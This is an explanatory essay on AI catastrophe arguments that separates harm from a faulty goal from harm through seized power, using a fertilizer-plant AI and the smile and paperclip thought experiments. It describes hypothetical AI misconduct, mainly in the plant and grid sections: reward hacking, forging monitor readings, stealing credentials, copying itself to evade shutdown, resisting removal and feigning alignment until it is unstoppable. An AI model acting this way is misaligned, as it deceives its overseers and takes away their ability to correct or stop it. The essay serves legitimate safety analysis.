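# Direct harm from a misspecified goal versus harm through acquired power in AI catastrophe arguments

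## Two routes from a faulty goal to a catastrophe

Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. Such a goal can lead to catastrophe by two routes. The first is direct harm, where achieving the goal is itself the catastrophe or causes it. A common example is an AI that makes people smile by paralyzing their facial muscles. Direct harm requires no more power than people gave the system. The second is harm through acquired power, where the catastrophe comes from what the system takes to achieve its goal, such as money, computers, or control over the people who might interfere. Many arguments about AI risk conflate the two, which can easily leave readers unsure which one is supposed to cause the catastrophe.

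To see the difference in a smaller case, suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of a fertilizer plant and tells it to maximize the tonnes shipped per day. The system controls only the line speed, the maintenance schedule and the ordering of raw materials.

### Misaligned behavior and plain malfunction

Many things can go wrong at the plant even when the system's goal is correct. For example, the system might misjudge a reactor's temperature and spoil a week's production while trying to do what the company asked.

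Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets such cases aside and uses *misaligned behavior* only for unintended behavior that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it guessed wrong about a share price, that is a failure of competence. Misaligned behavior is competent but unintended. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, and to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. At the fertilizer plant, skipping repairs because they don't count toward tonnes shipped is misaligned behavior.

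The distinction is not always sharp, and Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous account of when to blame the objective and when to blame something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), draws it slightly differently. In that paper, misalignment means a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so that even a bias that training has made instinctive counts, and its definition and Carlsmith's probably cover much the same cases. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misalignment does, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is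 no adversary.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when a system plans with a model of the world, a more accurate model should help if the system fails through incompetence, but can make things worse if it is planning toward the wrong goal, because it will plan toward that goal more effectively. For example, a plant controller with the wrong goal will find more repairs it can skip if it understands the machinery better.

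### Where a faulty goal comes from

A misspecified objective is a goal, reward or instruction that leaves out or misstates part of what its designers want. "Tonnes shipped" leaves out the workers, the nearby river and the condition of the machines. It is also a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. The company chose it because shipping more tonnes normally means a healthier business.

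Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on a stated objective without doing what its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead. They attribute the failure to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. A better algorithm would not have helped, and might have hurt, since strong algorithms find loopholes that weak ones miss.

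A system can also acquire a wrong goal in training even when the designers stated the right one. In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples, including one retold in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), an overview of the arguments for catastrophic risk. An agent learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields because they helped against the monsters. In a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Something similar could happen at the plant if the company trained its controller in a simulator where every full truck held sound fertilizer. Even if the company correctly rewarded the controller for sound fertilizer,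 the controller might learn to fill trucks instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, when designers state a goal badly and the system then generalizes it badly.

None of this settles how much harm to expect. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that a system which valued human tea-drinking very slightly too much would count as misaligned on common definitions. Some misalignment is therefore unsurprising, and an argument for catastrophe has to show misalignment far more harmful than this.

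### Power and instrumental convergence

By *power* Carlsmith means, roughly, the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money and computing capacity qualify, and so do access to other systems, influence over people and simply staying switched on. The claim linking faulty goals to power is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, power among them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual list of these means in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), building on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro:

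- Staying in operation. A goal that reaches into the future is more likely to come about if the agent is still around to work on it. The plant controller ships nothing once someone has switched it off.
- Keeping its present goals. If the managers change the target from tonnes to safety, fewer tonnes will ship, and by the present target that is a loss. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy.
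- Better cognition. Improved reasoning and more information usually mean better decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much of either.
- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resources. With advanced enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, including goals that look modest.

Bostrom qualified the list. Agents that can't gather resources easily may find it not worth the effort, and nobody fully understands the strategic reasons that apply to agents facing rivals of similar strength. The thesis also covers only which means an agent will value, not exactly what it will do to get them.

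How much the instrumental convergence hypothesis supports is in dispute. Thorstad separates three claims that are often made together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because people have other values that they will not give up for money. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third and strongest claim, which Thorstad thinks the leading defenses fail to establish.

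Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, arguing that the thesis contains at least some truth but may predict little, because we can't always tell which options give an agent more power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the thesis but also treats it as an empirical claim that could be false of real systems. For instance, training might produce a system that plans cleverly toward a bad goal but never considers plans that involve taking control.

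### The same plant, by both routes

A faulty goal can cause harm directly. The controller runs the line at full speed around the clock and keeps postponing the replacement of a worn pipe. The pipe bursts, ammonia drifts over the nearest town, and people may die. The controller has changed only the line speed and the maintenance schedule, which the company put under its control. When the managers slow the line down, it does nothing to stop them. Carlsmith gives a similar example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A, although its designers meant town B to have some as well. The AI does not hack into extra computers to serve town A better, and it does not resist when people come to remove it.

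Now suppose the controller learns that the managers slow the line after every complaint. It steals the password to the emissions monitor and feeds the inspectors false readings. It moves company money to lock in a supplier. It puts a copy of itself on an outside server so that production will continue if someone shuts down the original. The theft and deception are already harms, and they may also lead to a larger one by leaving the managers unable to slow the line at all.

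A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the harm would have happened if the system had used only the controls people gave it. The pipe would still have burst, but the months of poisoned air hidden by forged readings probably would not have happened.

The objective is the same in both versions of the plant. A faulty objective is a *cause* of the failure, and seizing power is a *path* the failure can take, so misspecification and power-seeking are not competing explanations, and a disaster can involve both, as the second version does. Power-seeking also doesn't show that the objective was misspecified. A controller whose goal of filling trucks came from goal misgeneralization would find the password just as useful as one whose owners told it to maximize tonnes. Bales and colleagues mention that people might also deliberately build systems with power-seeking goals, in which case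 instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain why the systems seek power.

The two routes nearly merge in some cases. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a very advanced system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value. If that signal is the objective, taking control and achieving the objective are a single act. By the test above, this still counts as acquired power because nobody meant the system to have that control, but a complete account would include both the bad objective and the seizure of control.

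### Power that people hand over

An AI system can also have granted power, which is control that people deliberately hand over, all at once or bit by bit. The company likes the controller's figures, so it puts the controller in charge of the hiring budget, then the safety budget, then its eleven other plants. Bales and colleagues give the example of militaries that might let AI systems control drones.

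Giving an AI system more power increases the direct harm it can do. A controller running twelve plants to maximize tonnes produced can pollute twelve rivers without exceeding its authority. The grant of power can also become a harm itself if the company comes to depend on the controller so heavily that it can no longer take the plants back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from the International AI Safety Report to distinguish kinds of loss of control. In passive loss of control, competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions until the decisions are too complex or opaque to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems work against oversight. The study covers only the active, power-seeking kind, on the grounds that it is harder to recover from a system that resists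 correction than from one that is merely unpredictable.

Others think the passive kind could be just as permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could push humans out of influence without any coordinated power-seeking, as machines become the more competitive choice for labor, decision-making and even companionship. On this account, it could happen even if each system were aligned with its designers' intentions, so it does not require a faulty objective. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI could cause enough disruption to leave people without control even if no AI had acquired it.

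The line between granted and acquired power is blurry. Carlsmith lists lying to people and making them more reliant on the system as possible power-seeking behaviors, and notes that a system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. If the controller hid its accidents to win control of the other eleven plants, the company consented without knowing about the accidents, so it makes more sense to call that power acquired.

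### What the evidence has to settle

A cloud of ammonia over a town would be a disaster, but far from an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify. On most views, permanent loss of control over the future by surviving humans would too, although Carlsmith acknowledges that someone optimistic about what the AI systems would do with the future could disagree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines this loss as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is heading and have no realistic way to regain it, however numerous and prosperous they remain. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose, not with humanity knowingly choosing, for good reasons, to share power with them.

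Carlsmith sets a very high bar for catastrophe. He counts AI power-seeking as high-impact once it has done roughly a trillion dollars of damage in total, and he treats the growth from there to the disempowerment of nearly everyone as a separate step that might not happen.

It is unclear whether the famous examples show direct harm from a faulty goal or harm through acquired power. The forced smiles and the universe full of paperclips both begin with a badly chosen goal, and Bostrom classified them separately, as perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion, but either disaster might require enormous power. Carlsmith considers power-seeking the more likely route to existential catastrophe, chiefly because people could contain direct harm from a faulty goal. Much depends on how much control people will already have given AI systems by the time something goes wrong.

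Experiments alone cannot yet settle the question. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment.

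## What the smile and paperclip examples show

Nobody has built a machine that froze people's faces into grins or turned a planet into paperclips. Both stories are thought experiments, so they can show what follows from a set of assumptions but not how likely the assumptions are. Writers on AI risk lean on them heavily anyway, often without specifying whether the goal or the power causes the disaster. Asking the same four questions about each story helps to separate the two:

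- What is the AI's objective?
- Where is the fault in it?
- What could the AI do with only the power people gave it?
- What further power does the disaster require?

### Rewarding machines for human smiles

The smile example began as a proposal for making AI safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) argued that rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could not restrain very intelligent machines, because rules are ambiguous and the machines might search them for loopholes. Hibbard wanted to give the machines values instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire that recognizer into a much more capable machine, which would receive positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when they were not. The machine would also learn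 to predict people's future happiness and plan for it.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might then earn reward by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

The objective in this design is to produce *signs* of happiness, a proxy for happiness itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the gap between the two would be fatal. In an email exchange with Hibbard in May 2003, he pointed out that a euphoria drug or quintillions of microscopic mannequins would also produce the signs. The design would appear to work as long as the AI was physically unable to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. In a book chapter he drafted three years later, the mannequins became tiny molecular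 pictures of smiley faces, tiled across the galaxy.

Hibbard found this absurd. In 2003 he replied that any truly intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that this model would connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but this had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he added that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradicted each other, because the AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

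Yudkowsky answered, most fully in the essay *Magical Categories*, that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can tell a smiley from a face because their pixels differ, but the training photos don't determine whether an AI will classify both as smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and vastly more ways to sort them all into "smile" and "not a smile". Even a million labeled photos would leave an astronomical number of sortings that fit every label. The AI's learning method determines which one it ends up with. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story, which he admits may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network correctly classified all 100 photos they had held back for testing, then did no better than chance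 at the Pentagon. All the tank photos had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize clouds.

An AI's power also affects whether anyone would notice such an error. Yudkowsky argued in June 2006 that a young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, people's disapproval matters very little to it compared with the reward from an enormous number of smileys.

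Later that month Hibbard repudiated the hard-wired recognizer, though he was still not sure that it would inevitably fail, and he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on his 2001 paper. His newer design, first published in 2004, had two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when humans agreed with its judgments. The other would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward. Nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this too. Yudkowsky thought the change made no difference, because an AI with enough power could mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

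Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by a smile. But his revised design, which relies on people's agreement, only helps as long as the AI can't replace or manipulate those people, because otherwise it could produce the agreement itself.

*Magical Categories* also contains a simpler version of the disaster that avoids the dispute about recognition. Suppose the AI learns exactly what Hibbard would call a human smile. While it is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing its programmers, so it behaves well. Once it has its own advanced technology, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. The AI has classified these smiles correctly, and the fault is that its designers rewarded smiles when they wanted happiness.

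Hibbard's plan gave the machine a great deal of power to start with. He expected machine intelligence to run in the servers behind every significant man-made object and to talk with billions of people at once. Without acquiring any more power, such a machine could do direct harm on a very large scale by flattering people, keeping them amused, and steering them toward whatever made them look and sound content, including drugs. Wiring up everyone's face would take much more power, because the machine would need physical access to billions of people and some way to overcome those who resisted. To tile the galaxy, it would also need spacecraft and molecular manufacturing.

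### Patching the goal

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extended the smile example into a series of failed fixes, which the philosopher John Danaher summarizes for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The programmers tell the AI to make people smile, perhaps imagining that it will tell jokes. Instead, it paralyzes people's facial muscles into smiles, which is more efficient. When the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmers then tell it to make people happy instead, and it puts electrodes into the pleasure centers of their brains.

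Each repair rules out one method and leaves the AI free to find another that the programmers did not imagine. The idea is very old, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on the same chapter, compares it to stories about genies and King Midas. One commenter points out that genies in fiction often trick people on purpose. The AI has no such motive, and disregards what people left unsaid only as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

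Bostrom accepts that the AI may fully understand what the programmers meant. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it has reason to care about their intentions only when this helps it achieve that goal. For example, it might pretend to share them until it had a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Danaher is wary of this step because he thinks it significantly limits what we can learn about an AI. If an AI might be pretending, its good behavior is much weaker evidence of a good goal, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against Bostrom's worry. Danaher also mentions Richard Loosemore, a critic who argued that the whole problem assumes a style of AI that nobody has to build.

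The repairs to the goal change what the AI does to people's bodies, but not how much power it needs. A robot in a cosmetic clinic could freeze the faces of its own patients with the syringes it already had. That would be horrible, but it would harm only those patients. To freeze everybody's face, or put electrodes in everybody's brain, the AI has to reach people who never came to the clinic and who will fight back. So although the frozen smile is the usual example of direct harm, the version that threatens humanity depends on acquired power, unless people have already given the AI something close to control over everyone's body.

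Power lets the AI impose the disaster on everyone, but the result is bad because the goal is faulty. If a human government forced the same operation on its citizens, their lives would be just as ruined.

### A million paperclips and a remaining doubt

Bostrom calls the smile cases perverse instantiation, because the AI satisfies the stated goal in a way that violates what people intended. In infrastructure profusion, the AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, and people lose the space and materials they needed. Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation, which seems fair, since nobody intended the infrastructure either. The distinction is still useful because in infrastructure profusion the building work can hurt people even if the result is harmless, whereas in perverse instantiation the result itself hurts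 them.

The clearest case of harm through acquired power is Bostrom's example of an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote. A proof would harm nobody, and with only the computers its owners gave it, the AI would use some electricity and either find a proof or fail. In Bostrom's story, it rebuilds the solar system into *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The goal is flawed because it sets no limit on the resources the AI may use, and all of the harm comes from the AI taking those resources.

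Bostrom also describes an AI that maximizes its own future reward signal. If it hijacked the signal, as the system imagined by Krakovna and colleagues does, it would still have a reason to protect the signal for as long as possible, and more resources would help it do so.

Bostrom argues that replacing a goal of maximizing something with a limited goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, would not solve the problem. A sensible AI would never be completely certain it had succeeded. Its count might be wrong or its sensors faulty, so it would keep making paperclips, or build a huge computer to think about ways it might have failed.

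Suppose an AI values an outcome at 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. After its first count, it puts the chance of a shortfall at one in a million. Each recount would have a 90% chance of catching any remaining shortfall, and the AI would then make the missing paperclips.

| Recounts | Remaining chance of a shortfall | Value of the latest recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | none |
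| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000009 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00000009 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000000009 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000000009 |

The value of another recount shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. Under this goal, everything else the AI could do, including stopping, is worth exactly zero, so the AI always chooses another recount. Suppose instead that each recount carried a penalty of one billionth of the value of the whole goal. The third recount would still be worth nine billionths, but the fourth would be worth less than the penalty, so the AI would stop after three. The AI keeps recounting because the goal gives no weight to anything else, and doubt alone would not be enough. In practice, the penalty would have to reflect the things people care about, and designers who knew how to write all of those into an objective would already have solved much of the problem.

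Given the same numbers, Bostrom's story works only if the AI is so strong that it is almost certain to win. After the first count, the AI has a one-in-a-million doubt that it has met its goal, so using all the matter in the universe could raise its probability of success by at most one in a million. If trying to take over the planet carried even a 1% chance that people would melt the paperclips down, the expected loss would be about ten thousand times the largest possible gain. An AI with this goal would do better to stop unless its chance of losing the paperclips was below one in a million.

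Danaher considers another repair, in which the AI only needs to be 95% sure that it has reached the goal. In the example above, it would be finished after the first count. Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees the AI would choose a method that people find sensible. Building a modest factory would get it past 95%, but so would conquering the planet, and the goal gives it no reason to prefer the factory. Danaher ends up unsure what to make of so many far-fetched possibilities, which he suspects might or might not become probable with a sufficiently advanced AI.

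One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed asking for ten paperclips without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world, and argued that an AI able to understand the first part of the request could understand the rest. This probably underestimates the difficulty, since "disturbing the world" is much harder to define than "ten paperclips", but it's fair to object that Bostrom's examples often leave out conditions that a real designer would at least try to include. The post suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill should give an AI less reason to build infrastructure.

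Both of Bostrom's categories belong to what he calls *malignant* failures, which involve human extinction. According to the reading-group post, such a failure presupposes a lot of success, because someone first has to build an agent of unprecedented competence. Danaher likewise describes the AI in these stories as already having a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. So the examples show a good deal about what a faulty goal would lead to once nobody could stop the AI, but very little about how the AI would reach that position.

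A third category in Bostrom's chapter, *mind crime*, doesn't fit this pattern. In mind crime, an AI runs simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings, and then mistreats or deletes them. If such simulations are possible, the harm could happen entirely inside the computers people had given the AI.

### Who invented the paperclip maximizer, and what it meant

The paperclip maximizer is an AI whose only goal is making as many paperclips as possible. Its origin is disputed. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, about an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented a paper with the same example at a conference that summer, but he probably wrote it some months earlier, so it's unclear from the dates who thought of it first. Yudkowsky believes he sent an even earlier message,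 and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

The community's reference pages have changed whom they credit for the paperclip maximizer. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom. Its successor on the Alignment Forum, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credits Yudkowsky, and the edit history shows that an intermediate version credited conversations between the two men.

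Bostrom uses the paperclip example twice in his 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first uses it to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. A few pages later, he uses it to illustrate a mistake. A well-meaning team of programmers gets the goal system badly wrong, and the superintelligence starts to transform the earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The natural reading of this second use is that the objective is misspecified.

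Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different story, in which nobody asked for paperclips. The designers tried to give the AI some other goal, lost control of what it learned, and ended up with an AI whose goal looks random to humans. The most efficient way to satisfy this goal is to make tiny molecular shapes that look a bit like paperclips. Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that people kept taking the story to be about a foolish instruction, and the Alignment Forum page now calls the AI a "squiggle maximizer" to prevent this. The squiggle version is closer to goal misgeneralization than to a misspecified objective. It is more extreme than the case of the apple-gathering agent that kept collecting shields, because a squiggle has no obvious connection with anything the designers rewarded.

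Yudkowsky's account is hard to check against the 2003 message, which doesn't explain how the AI got its goal. Bostrom's paper does explain this, and the popular reading matches what he wrote. So the name "squiggle maximizer" suits Yudkowsky's idea, but that doesn't mean everyone else has misunderstood the paperclip example. The AI needs the same amount of power to destroy the world whether its goal came from a bad instruction or from bad luck in training.

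### Whether all the harm lies in the taking

A few more paperclips harm nobody. Suppose a stationery company puts a paperclip maximizer in charge of one factory, and it uses only the machines and steel budget it was given. It will ignore sales figures and fill warehouses with unwanted paperclips, and the company may go bankrupt. The LessWrong Wiki page describes a maximizer of roughly human intelligence that would collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. All of this would be only a nuisance unless the maximizer's efforts to earn money grew out of control.

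In the paperclip example, the catastrophe begins when the AI takes things that people need. This suggests that all the harm comes from the AI taking matter, energy and control, not from the paperclips themselves. If the AI made trillions of paperclips out of asteroids that nobody would ever use, people on Earth could carry on as before. But if it seized every mine, power station and computer on Earth and broke down before making a single paperclip, people would suffer nearly everything they suffer in the original story. Frozen smiles, by contrast, would be terrible even if the AI had taken nothing.

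A paperclip maximizer would gain very little from the atoms in human bodies, though the most famous line about such machines can obscure this. In a list of his views that Econlib (2016) published, Yudkowsky wrote that you are made of atoms the AI could use for paperclips, so leaving you alive means forgoing some. An adult body contains about four grams of iron and a paperclip weighs about a gram, so all of humanity would yield over 30 billion steel paperclips, while the iron in the Earth would yield about 2 × 10^27. A maximizer that dismantled the planet would kill everyone long before their atoms made any real difference to the total. It might also act against people much earlier, because they could switch it off.

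Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, later generalized the idea behind this test into a conjecture that faulty goals tend to be catastrophic because of the incentive to seek power. Researchers have also named an experiment on language models after the paperclip maximizer.

But there is a good case against attributing all the harm in the paperclip example to acquired power. The goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, with no upper limit, so the best possible outcome for that goal is a universe in which every usable atom belongs to a paperclip. When the AI turns a mountain into paperclips, it is achieving its goal directly rather than gathering resources to use later. On this view, the loss of the mountain is part of success, just as a frozen face is in the smile example.

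Yudkowsky's wording on Econlib fits this objection fairly well. He first mentions people's atoms, as paperclips the AI would forgo, and only then adds that paperclip maximizers would "similarly" want to improve themselves, gain control of resources and persuade their programmers that they are friendly. Persuading programmers is clearly a means to making paperclips, whereas using up someone's atoms is closer to the end itself.

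How far the objection applies depends on what the AI takes. Matter can be both a means and an end for a paperclip maximizer, because the AI can make it into machines first and paperclips later. In Bostrom's description, the earth turns into manufacturing facilities, which are still means. Control over people is only a means, and the AI needs it early because people would try to stop it from dismantling the planet. People would therefore lose control of their future well before most of the paperclips existed. The claim that all the harm lies in the taking seems right about what hurts people, but it is wrong to treat everything the AI takes as only a means.

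The paperclip example depends heavily on the goal having no limit. For the AI that wanted exactly a million paperclips, a takeover made no sense unless it was almost certain to succeed. A maximizer without a limit that already had a million paperclips could hope to make 2 × 10^27 from the Earth's iron. If it valued every paperclip equally, it would stake the million on any takeover with a better chance than about one in two sextillion, unless waiting would improve its odds. Such an AI might well try too early and fail, which would at least warn people. To succeed, it would still have to be very powerful, or face a society that had already handed over much of its work to AI systems. The Alignment Forum page also raises the second possibility. If AI systems ran most of an automated economy, one of them might take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick, without first becoming superintelligent.

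A goal that many people admire could lead to the same disaster as maximizing paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian agent, one that tries to bring about as much well-being as possible, would in theory also kill everyone if it had enough power. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, and the same atoms could become "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The utilitarian agent and the paperclip maximizer would both use up everyone's atoms because each tries to get as much as possible of one thing out of all the matter there is.

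Some goals with a natural limit can also be achieved by killing people. The Alignment Forum page gives the example of an AI that is supposed to eliminate cancer and does so by vaporizing all humans. After that, there is no human cancer, and the AI needs no further matter or energy. It needed power to vaporize everyone, but giving up that power afterward would not reduce the harm.

### An AI that can bring about any outcome

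In his 2016 Arbital entry *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could directly bring about any outcome it chose. If running its code would then lead to disaster, only a lack of knowledge and power keeps the program from hurting them. He thinks they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power suddenly. Similarly, if NASA found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up, its engineers would fix the program, even if the planets wouldn't line up for another century.

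An AI with unlimited power would pass the test if it noticed that something strange had happened and suspended itself until its programmers could look into it, even if it couldn't use that power well. Yudkowsky also wants physical precautions, such as a cage that blocks radio signals, as a second line of defense behind a goal that is safe by itself.

One commenter thought the standard too ambitious for a system with many interacting parts. The commenter agreed it would be nice if such a system stayed safe when one part became omniscient and the others didn't, but did not expect gaps that large to open up unnoticed. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead and then limit it or shut down. The disagreement is mostly about how likely big jumps in power are. Even if such jumps never happen, the test is useful for understanding the classic examples.

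In some of the disaster scenarios, an all-powerful AI would have no reason to hurt anyone. An omniscient AI would already know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so it would not need to turn the solar system into computronium. An AI that wants exactly a million paperclips could create them and be certain they exist, so it would not need to keep recounting them. Neither AI would be safe by Yudkowsky's standard, since a world with a million paperclips and no people satisfies the goal just as well as one with people in it.

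The smile maximizer and the unlimited paperclip maximizer are just as dangerous if they already have all the power there is. An AI whose goal is smiles immediately freezes every face in a smile, and one whose goal is as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclips without first building mines and factories. Neither AI has to steal a password, deceive its programmers or resist a shutdown, because there is nothing left for it to acquire. A monitor that looked only for attempts to gain power would detect nothing in either case, though the faulty goal would still kill everyone or leave them with frozen faces.

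## The argument that power is what makes misalignment catastrophic

Carlsmith argues that a faulty goal probably won't lead to an existential catastrophe unless the AI also tries to gain or keep power. He reasons that real systems start with whatever control people give them, and that people can usually take it back. An AI that started with all the power there is would have none left to seek, but nobody is likely to build one.

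### Damage that works against the repair crew

The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can be terrible, but it is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but as Carlsmith puts it, it isn't *trying* to spread, and it has no intelligence to use against the people containing it. A capable AI that wanted power would be trying to spread, and it might be better at planning than the people containing it. Carlsmith grants that germs, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imaginary machines that copy themselves without end) are closer to such an AI than fallout is, because they replicate, but they can't plan either.

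An AI that has a faulty goal but doesn't seek power is much easier to deal with than one that does, because it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and won't try to keep that power when people step in to stop it. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

In his electrical grid example, the AI supplies only town A during a storm, and people in town B could freeze, or die in a hospital without power. But they would notice the blackout at once, it would affect nobody outside the grid, and the engineers could stop using the AI the next morning.

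In the power-seeking version, the AI hacks into outside computers to work out better ways of getting electricity to town A, and it resists when the engineers try to remove it. Its goal and the storms are the same as before, but the AI now works against the engineers. If they cut off one set of stolen computers, it has a reason to find another.

Whether a real system would move from the first version to the second depends on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith's version of the hypothesis covers only AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand the world well enough to see what more power would get them. If such a system plans toward a faulty goal in some situations, Carlsmith thinks we should expect it, by default, to seek unintended power in some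 situations too. Power helps with achieving goals almost by definition, since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one among them. (Turner and colleagues worked a version of this idea into mathematical theorems.)

A common objection is that most people don't try to seize power. Carlsmith replies that for most people it isn't worth the effort. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Another objection is that humans like power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems will have a different history. This doesn't affect the argument, which rests on how useful power is, not on where the desire for it came from. Carlsmith thinks a related objection is better. No one was trying to keep humans from seeking power as they evolved, whereas AI developers can try to build systems that don't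 seek it, and this may turn out not to be very hard.

He also doesn't think every unintended use of power is alarming. A police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions has done something bad without threatening civilization.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout, generalized a similar idea: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

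An optimal policy is a way of acting that best achieves the agent's goal. Turner means policies that remain optimal as the agent cares more and more about the future, and counts a goal as aligned only if all such policies do what we want. The claim is about agents in the real world or a comparably complicated environment, so a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly doesn't refute it.

Turner measures catastrophe by *attainable utility*, which is how well an agent could achieve its goals from its present position if it acted as well as possible. A catastrophe for humanity is something that destroys our ability to get what we want. The conjecture then rests on two claims:

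- While people still control the future, their attainable utility stays reasonably high, so no catastrophe has happened yet.
- Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control away only in order to gain power for its own goal.

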